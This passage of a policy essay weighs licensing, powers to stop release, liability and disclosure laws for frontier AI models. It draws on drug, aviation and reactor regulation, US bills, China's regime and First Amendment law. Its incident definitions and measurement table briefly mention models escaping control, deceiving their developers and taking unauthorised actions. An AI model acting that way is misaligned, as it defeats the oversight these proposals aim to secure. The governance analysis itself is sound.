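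Even with enough staff, access and time, a scheme like this would let a developer release a model that testers had warned against. The developer would have to disclose the warning and might later be liable for damage. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the blueprint, but calls it the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because a court cannot undo a catastrophe.

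## The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing would forbid developers to release the most capable AI models until a regulator had approved them. They think these models differ from most products, for which fines and lawsuits after harm occurs are enough protection. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes, for example, can recall the cars and compensate the people they injured.

Supporters of licensing favor it mainly because some harms, such as the spread of an engineered virus, are irreversible. The threat of having to pay damages is also weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, whether it causes that much damage or fifty times as much, so its shareholders have no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

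Developers also gain from haste. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models roughly as governments certify aircraft, argues that the rewards of frontier AI go to a few companies while the risks fall on everyone, and that intense competition tempts companies to skimp on safety. Anthropic, which competes under this pressure, delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A licence requirement would make every company selling in the country go through the same examination, so a careful developer would lose less by being careful. However, the requirement would not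 slow a rival that sells only abroad.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

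The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. This was closer to a power to block than to a licence. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time and kept the drug off the market. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require clinical trials and the FDA's explicit approval, and extended the time limit to 180 days. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that public safety should not depend on one official's persistence, since a less persistent reviewer might have let the 60 days run out.

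Thalidomide still caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. The manufacturer had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, and experimental drugs did not need approval. An AI developer could cause harm in much the same way by using an unapproved model internally or sharing it with selected partners.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it to carry passengers. *Certified Safe* credits this system with a record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. That figure overstates the FAA's success because it leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people in a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. (It also predates a collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67, although the airliner's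 design was not to blame.) The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand the new flight-control software. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests without being able to check them could likewise approve a dangerous model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally approves reactors in two stages, with a permit to build and a later licence to operate, so an owner can spend billions on a plant without knowing whether it will ever run. Since 1989 applicants have been able to seek both approvals at once if the design is settled enough to judge. AI developers would presumably also prefer a single early decision, but a regulator could not responsibly make one before the model existed.

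### How approval works

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. The applicant has to provide the evidence, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. If nobody can tell whether a model would help an amateur make a virus, a regulator under a licensing law can refuse the model because it hasn't been shown to be safe. A government that only has the power to block models may have to allow its release because it can't prove that the model is dangerous.

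The law also has to specify how much evidence is enough. The FDA asks for well-controlled clinical trials. For large airliners, the FAA wants any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No AI regulator could use a figure like that today, because nobody has a failure rate for a model's judgement comparable to the rates engineers can measure for parts such as valves.

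*Certified Safe* therefore proposes a list of specific requirements for each model. A developer planning a training run above some large compute threshold would first apply for a training authorisation, describing the model, the timetable, the abilities it expected to appear during training, and its safety and security measures. The regulator would verify those measures. During the monitored training run, the regulator would write the list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each requirement to show that the model met it. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" setting the conditions of use and the precautions the developer had to maintain.

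Conditions make a licence more flexible than a yes or no. A regulator might let a developer offer a model through a website but not publish its weights, or might limit its hacking abilities to customers who defend networks. The regulator can also withdraw approval later. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months until Boeing had corrected the software and the agency had approved new training for pilots. A regulator could withdraw a hosted model even faster, but approval to publish a model's weights is effectively permanent.

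Existing regimes require explicit approval for only some steps. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States notifies the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It needs explicit approval only for general sale. This makes sense for drugs because a trial exposes few people and doctors can stop it. It would make less sense for AI if a model could escape its developer's control or leak during testing, which is one reason *Certified Safe* puts its first approval before training.

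### Carpenter's doubts about the fit

Carpenter and Ezell warn that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI poorly. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule sold at a stated dose for a stated illness, but developers keep changing an AI model after release, so a regulator would have to decide which versions needed a new licence.

The harms of frontier AI are also harder to quantify than those of a drug. If 30 of 3,000 patients taking a new drug develop liver damage, the FDA can estimate the risk for the next million. Regulators can't estimate a new model's effects on society this way, because nobody can run a trial across 3,000 societies. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, which means that people cannot put a reliable probability on the outcome.

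They also note that AI risks can spread from one person to another, whereas most drugs harm only the patients who take them. Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train a model, another adapt it, a third run it and a fourth build it into a product. A licence held by the first company may therefore not control what the others do.

These are good reasons not to copy drug law, but they do not show that a regulator should lack the power to refuse approval. An approval law could cover the model together with its tools and safeguards, and require a new decision when any of them changed substantially. The uncertainty is harder to deal with, but it affects the other kinds of review equally, since taking away a reviewer's veto does not reduce it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve their tests first. *Certified Safe* favours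 licensing but concedes that researchers still need reliable experiments, a full list of requirements for safe deployment, and ways to detect models that companies use secretly.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one, and the two errors are connected. Suppose that 2 percent of submitted models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of those and passes 95 percent of the safe ones.

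Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The test catches 16 and misses 4. Of the 980 safe models, it passes 931 and wrongly fails 49. The regulator therefore refuses 65 models, or 6.5 percent, and is right about only a quarter of them. It approves 935, of which 4, or about 0.4 percent, are dangerous. In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous models, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *c* the share of safe models that it passes, then:

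dangerous share of approved models = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

The result depends on which part of the test improves.

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models passed | Models refused | Refusals that are right | Approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5.9% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 95% | 6.5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 6.8% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99% | 2.6% | 62% | 0.4% |
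| 95% | 99% | 2.9% | 66% | 0.1% |

Catching more of the dangerous models makes the approved ones safer but barely reduces the share of refusals that are mistaken. Passing more of the safe models reduces that share but barely makes the approved ones safer, so a regulator that wants both results has to get better at catching dangerous models and at passing safe ones.

Supporters of licensing can accept that most refusals would be wrong. In the original example, the regulator wrongly refuses about three safe models for every dangerous one it stops. If we ignore the costs of testing and delay, this trade-off is worthwhile as long as a dangerous model does more than three times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. A developer's loss of a few months of sales is real but small compared with an epidemic. The argument weakens if dangerous models are rarer. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, a regulator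 using the same test wrongly refuses about 62 safe models for each dangerous one it stops.

If developers could resubmit every refused model once without changing it, and the second result did not depend on the first, about 7 of the 20 dangerous models would get through instead of 4. Before retesting a model, a regulator should therefore ask what the developer has changed.

The number of frontier models is also small, so a regulator would learn slowly from its mistakes. If it reviewed 30 models a year, it would refuse about two of them and approve a dangerous one about every eight years. Without the test, a dangerous model would be released about every 20 months. The regulator could be blocking most dangerous models and still have little evidence of it beyond a short list of refusals, and most of those refusals would be mistaken.

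### Licences and powers to stop

Most of the American plans from 2026 that people describe as licensing do not require a developer to wait for approval. Amodei's June essay is one example. It compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, and says later ones may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules. But the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is looser than the comparison suggests. Developers would test their models, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps or did them badly, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

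Anthropic offers legislators several options for limiting the agency's power. One would let the agency act only on evaluators' findings and procedural faults, not on its own assessment of the risk. If a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly cleared a model, the agency would have no ground to stop it. By contrast, the FAA can refuse a certificate because its own engineers are not satisfied. The framework does include useful protections against lenient evaluators, such as having the agency rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random.

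A confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress dropped some of those protections. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), evaluators could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

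A licensing law would put the burden of proof on the developer, but under the draft the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a high threshold. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives that threshold as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the draft never requires the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic has understandable reasons to fear arbitrary orders after the June export controls, but the draft would also make justified orders very difficult. The company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's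 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is stronger. It proposes risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use, as well as release, through a defined administrative process. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. This waiting period would apply without proof of danger, but it is not a licence, because developers could go ahead once it ended.

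The Senate draft discussed in September would have let companies go to court to challenge a decision to block a model, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to go to court before blocking one. The senators had not agreed on who should do the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to do them (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

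The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. It grew out of a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act also sets standards for the evaluators who examine models. Both the act and Amodei's November plan involve official approval of testers, which can be confused with approval of models.

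| Plan | What it covers | Who reviews | Ground for refusing or stopping | Licence or power to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Large developers' models above 10^25 FLOP | Independent evaluators, then an agency | Significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate review | Power to stop, perhaps only through a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | Power to stop, by court order only |
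| Amodei's November plan | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | The developer, official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Unacceptable risk to the public | Power to stop, plus a waiting period |
| Senate draft | The most capable models | Not agreed | The government judges the model unsafe | Power to stop |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Evaluators who meet federal standards | Serious risk from the model | Power to stop |
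| Review demanded by Sanders's Moratorium Act | AI products | The federal government | Not safe and effective, or a threat to workers, rights or humanity | Licence |
| *Certified Safe* | Training runs above a large compute threshold, and the resulting models | A regulator | Any requirement not met | Licence, in two stages |

Only the last two would make developers wait for approval, and neither is close to becoming law. The time limits in Anthropic's framework and draft bill mostly apply to developers and evaluators, such as the 15 days allowed for reporting a serious incident. A licensing law would also need a deadline for the regulator, like the FDA's 180 days, or an official could block a model by never deciding.

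### China's approval regime

China already requires something close to a licence for public AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require the provider of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the service to the public. Officials call this filing, but in practice they test the service and can reject it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year.

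A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what providers have to show. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. A provider must sample at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. It must then ask the model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

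The limit on refusing harmless questions is sensible, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. But these are tests of content, much of it political, and none of the pass marks is for hacking, biological weapons or escape from human control. A 90 percent pass mark would also be useless for such dangers, because one good set of instructions for a weapon could be enough. The rules do not apply to a model that a company only develops or uses internally.

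China's experience shows that a government can run an approval process for AI. Officials cleared hundreds of services, and Chinese companies stayed near the frontier. It provides much less evidence about whether a regulator could judge catastrophic risks, which are harder to test for than forbidden opinions. It also shows how easily a government can use a licence to control what people read.

### Critics who think these plans are too weak

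The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports most of Amodei's November plan but thinks it would gain far too little time. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pre-training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

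These are median results from the group's own model, and Lifland says the first two are highly uncertain. They depend on how quickly AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has been able to observe in full. Still, the comparison is useful because it shows that delaying one training run matters less than restricting how the company uses its best models every day.

The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful developers and good laws can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could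 without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

Lifland also doubts that anyone can assess the risks well enough to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He would still give the government the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. But he would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than decide model by model. A regulator could enforce a cap without judging whether a particular model is safe, although it would have to check how companies use their chips.

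A strict licensing law could lead to much the same result as a pause. If developers had to show with high confidence that a superintelligent model was safe, and none of them could, the regulator would have to reject every application. If the government had only the power to stop models, it would have to prove that each one was dangerous.

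## The case against compulsory review before release

Opponents of compulsory review think most of the harm from a mistaken refusal falls on the people who would have used the model and have to wait for it. Some of them would have used it for protection, such as a hospital looking for flaws in its own network. Supporters of licensing tend to count only a few months of lost sales.

### Delay, incumbents and foreign rivals

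In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Castro points out that developers often build a new model in months, whereas the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. No current American proposal would take nearly that long, and Senator Warner's bill would give testers 21 days. But such limits can grow, as the FDA's limit for new drugs did when it went from 60 days to 180. People also blame reviewers more for dangerous approvals than for lost benefits, so reviewers have a reason to ask for more time.

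The benefits lost by refusing a release are hard to see in advance. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that no lawmaker or regulator 30 years ago expected the internet to support so many small online businesses. Nobody can list the companies that a refusal would prevent, even though a reviewer can describe a cyberattack fairly precisely.

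Castro argues that the deeper problem is insecure code and unpatched systems, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. He would rather repair those systems than hold back the models. A regulator could partly combine the two approaches by letting defenders use a model before its general release, as Anthropic did when it gave Amazon, Google and others early access to Mythos. But Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, warn that small businesses and local governments often lack the staff to prepare. Those without the staff would benefit from a waiting period only if someone else repaired their systems.

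Delay can also make a model harder to oversee. In a comment that Encode reproduces, Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine. This is a good objection to reviewing models only before public release, but it is also a reason to extend the review to internal use.

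Compliance costs also fall hardest on small companies. A $10 million review would take a thousandth of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) doesn't question the sincerity of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, but notes that established companies have often sought regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* argues that open-source developers would probably lose out too.

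Exempting models below a compute threshold would address much of this objection. CSIS found that, by Epoch AI's estimates, only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. A start-up far below that threshold would pay nothing for review, but a dangerous model that was cheap to train would also escape review.

Castro's last practical objection is that foreign developers would continue, and anyone could download their open-weight models. American companies would bear the costs while criminals found similar abilities elsewhere. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, similarly argues that a ban can at best delay the problem. It assumes that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's and open models less than a year behind.

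A licence could bind foreign companies that sell to Americans, as drug law does, but it could not stop Americans from downloading foreign models. A delay of a few months would help more against hacking than against biological weapons, as would the head start in the June executive order.

### A lever for later governments

Castro argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once companies need permission to release a model. The Defense Department has been fighting since February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Castro thinks this dispute would have looked much different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

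Loesel (2026) argues against compulsory review in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. China's approval regime grew out of a simple duty to register algorithms, and Loesel expects American release conditions to expand in the same way. One administration might ask a developer to prove that its model will not help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

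China's experience is weak evidence for what would happen in the United States, because the Chinese government already controlled publishing and Chinese courts do not restrain it. But Loesel's mechanism does not depend on a tradition of censorship. A company with a finished model loses revenue every day it waits for approval, so it may accept a condition it could have defeated in court.

The Cato Institute shares these fears, and Londoño (2026), writing for Cato, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. But in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written in July after the export controls on Claude Fable, he called the improvised system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". He argues that a law passed by Congress would at least require public reasons, technical grounds and a chance to appeal. He wants a statute with those protections that covers only significant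 risks.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress also wants disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It notes that under secret rules the White House could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) cites the same lack of rules as a reason for compulsory vetting. The danger of political abuse is therefore a strong argument against giving officials a vague power, but it does not support keeping the present arrangement.

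### Voluntary testing, existing law and liability

Ball and Frazier propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI's tests revealed a serious cyber threat, it would tell the cybersecurity agency CISA, whose director could use an existing emergency fund to help public bodies and companies find and repair weaknesses. Developers would have reason to agree because they would want to avoid both blame for an attack and a compulsory system.

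The fund is available only if a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that mass deployment of a strong hacking model would probably be significant enough. It is less clear whether a release that might enable thousands of unknown attacks counts as a "specific" incident, so Congress might have to change the test.

The June executive order adopted a similar plan with a longer window. By the end of that month, Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, was calling the result a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew (*What Should Be Done*, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Voluntary testing also needs funding. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money, and Sexton says its $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing.

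Other opponents, such as the James Madison Institute, would rely on the agencies that already regulate each industry, because a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different issues from one that writes social media posts. This works well for known uses, but no industry regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it.

Lyons would rely mainly on companies' own incentives, reinforced by lawsuits. He argues that courts would learn from actual injuries which abilities and design choices cause harm, and that industry standards could develop from their decisions. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, stresses that fraud and similar wrongs are already illegal and that liability should fall on the person who commits them, whatever tool they used. These positions conflict, because if only the criminal is liable, lawsuits give the developer no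 reason to make the model safer.

Supporters of licensing point out that even under full liability, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $5 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would prevent expected damage worth fifty times its cost, yet the company would save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the insurer's own limit.

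Lawsuits also come after the harm, and victims would have to prove that the model caused it, which could be very difficult if an attacker had used several models. Liability is therefore a reasonable main safeguard against frequent, limited and traceable harms, but a poor one against a catastrophe.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose their precautions but not to wait for approval. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The California State Assembly described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

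California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The report must cover the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

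New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, with some differences that CSIS sets out.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must an outsider evaluate the developer? | No, but it must disclose whether one did | No, but it must disclose whether one did | Yes |
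| Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the state refuse a release? | No | No | No |

The first year of SB 53 showed that a state could pass a frontier AI law and that others would copy it. Developers kept releasing frontier models, so the duty to publish first evidently did not stop them. It is much harder to tell whether the law made anyone safer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Most of the evidence about incidents is not yet public. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests (California Legislature, *SB 53*), and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

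The definition of a reportable incident also leaves out a lot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's database would usually not count if nobody was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues say such break-ins are among the risks that became real during the year, and they urge California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

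Some opponents object even to this approach. Lawfare published a criticism of state laws that supporters present as experiments. A real experiment has a testable hypothesis and an analysis of the results, but a law without an expiry date tends to stay in force whatever the evidence shows. California could meet this objection by making the law expire unless legislators renew it.

### Would refusing a release be a prior restraint?

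American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that prevent speech before it occurs. A refusal to approve a model could be a prior restraint only if the model counts as speech.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two doctrines: Americans' right to receive information from any source, and companies' right to editorial control. Barthold says editorial control covers companies' choices of training data, objectives and safeguards.

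Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D*, they consider separately whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights, its training algorithms and the text people produce with it. In *Bernstein*, a case about publishing encryption software, a federal appeals court protected source code, which programmers read, but not object code, which instructs a machine. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because they are more like object code, but probably does protect the text and the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Refusing to approve a model's release would keep the public from receiving that text, so they advise legislators to assume strong protection.

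A direct ban on publishing particular information is a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case a test that requires the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They expect courts to apply this test to an order classifying AI research, but not to a licensing scheme, which they think courts would treat as an administrative prior restraint.

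An administrative restraint can be lawful if it has the safeguards that courts developed in cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. The last requirement is awkward for supporters of licensing, who want the developer to prove that a model is safe.

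A compulsory review scheme might avoid strict scrutiny if it were content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the subject or viewpoint of the speech. Strict scrutiny applies to content-based rules and requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral scheme has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial relationship to an important government interest, and it does not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards.

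Testing whether a model can break into a simulated network mainly examines conduct, while testing whether it will explain how to make a virus examines the content of its answers. The government's legal position may therefore be weakest where the danger is among the greatest. Mark and Scher still think the government could win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Lower courts have also upheld limits based on what software does, including export controls on a program that simulated nuclear reactions.

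Barthold's organisation, TechFreedom, is more pessimistic about AI regulation. Its paper *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* says most current proposals would fail strict scrutiny, but its examples are bans on chatbot companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice. Those bans concern a model's output much more directly than a test of its hacking ability does. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or AI output is speech, so a carefully written licensing law might survive a First Amendment challenge, but that is not guaranteed.

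### What administrative law requires

A president probably cannot create a licensing system without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright*, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers.

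The most likely existing legal authority for compulsory review is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used to require reports on AI testing. Ball and Frazier argue that the Act lets the government prioritise defence contracts, support production and gather information about industry, but not vet models. Mark and Scher also read it as a law for securing supplies, not for restricting software, and conclude that Congress should act. Ball and Frazier would use voluntary testing instead.

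A new agency would also have to justify its standards. A court can strike down a rule as arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Before issuing a significant rule, an agency normally needs a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, and a final review of up to another 90. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval to collect information from ten or more people or companies can take more than 200 days, though some of this work could overlap.

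Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. The exemption would let the agency act faster but would also remove the steps that let outsiders see and challenge its standards. As a compromise, the main standards could go through the full procedure while the agency updates individual tests quickly, with each update expiring after a year unless it went through public comment.

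Several other drafting choices would reduce the legal risk:

- Congress could state explicitly which agency may refuse a release, and on what grounds.
- The law could cover only named catastrophic dangers and forbid officials to consider a model's political views.
- It could set a firm deadline for the decision and provide a quick appeal to a court.
- For refusals based on what a model says, the government could bear the burden of proof.
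- The law could specify when a developer becomes entitled to a decision, which would reduce disputes about due process.

These choices would also answer part of the political objection, because an official with a deadline and a short list of permitted grounds has less to bargain with.

### How far the objections reach impact assessment

An impact assessment cannot prevent a release, but it can delay one if the developer has to finish it first. California's transparency report probably adds little time, because developers can write it largely from tests they have already run. A study of alternatives with a round of public comment could add months. The fixed costs of assessments also favour large companies, though thresholds help in the same way as they do under licensing.

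The objection about foreign models is weaker here. A government cannot make every foreign developer write an assessment, but its own experts can download an open-weight model, study it and publish what they find. Hospitals and software companies could use the findings as a warning, even though nobody could recall the model.

Officials who could not withhold permission would have less political leverage, but they could still demand repeated revisions or choose topics that embarrass a disfavoured company. The Cato Institute warns that even voluntary standards, combined with disclosure duties and audits, can push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. It suggests limiting these duties to specified catastrophic harms.

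The First Amendment also restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) says that courts often hold overly burdensome disclosure requirements unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The judges objected that the state was compelling companies to give opinions on a disputed subject and enlisting them as censors.

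Requiring developers to publish the results of a hacking test would be much easier to defend in court than requiring them to predict a model's effects on public debate, because test results are facts about a product. An assessment requirement written to withstand a legal challenge might therefore have to leave out some of the wider social effects that its supporters most want to study.

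## What a review would measure

Supporters of the rival positions disagree first about what counts as an effect. A planning officer would measure the water a data centre uses, a government tester would measure a model's hacking skill, and a trade union would measure the effect on jobs. These and other possible effects fall into six groups, some much easier to measure than others.

| Effect | Usable indicator | Baseline | Method | Maturity in late 2026 |
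|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effects of compute | Electricity, water and carbon dioxide | The site without the data centre | Engineering estimates, then meters | High for a site, lower for one model |
| Dangerous abilities: cyberattack | Length of task a model completes alone | Time a human expert needs | Repeated tests on simulated targets | Medium, because models outgrow the tests |
| Dangerous abilities: biological weapons | Share of novices who complete laboratory tasks | Novices with only the internet | Randomised trials and question tests | Medium for knowledge, low for practical help |
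| Dangerous abilities: automated AI research | Speed-up of a developer's research | The same staff without the model | Company records and outside checks | Low |
| Behaviour and loss of control | Rate of unauthorised actions | The previous model | Simulations and monitoring of real use | Low |
| Safeguards and security | Expert hours needed to get past them | The same model without safeguards | Attacks by hired testers | Medium |
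| Work, markets, opinion and rights | Output per worker, dependence on one supplier, shifts in opinion, error rates by group | Similar people or firms without the model | Trials, surveys and pilot projects | Medium for one use, low for a whole model |
| Cumulative effects of many models | Total risk from all available models | A fixed date in the past | Repeating the same tests over the years | Low |

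### Physical effects of compute

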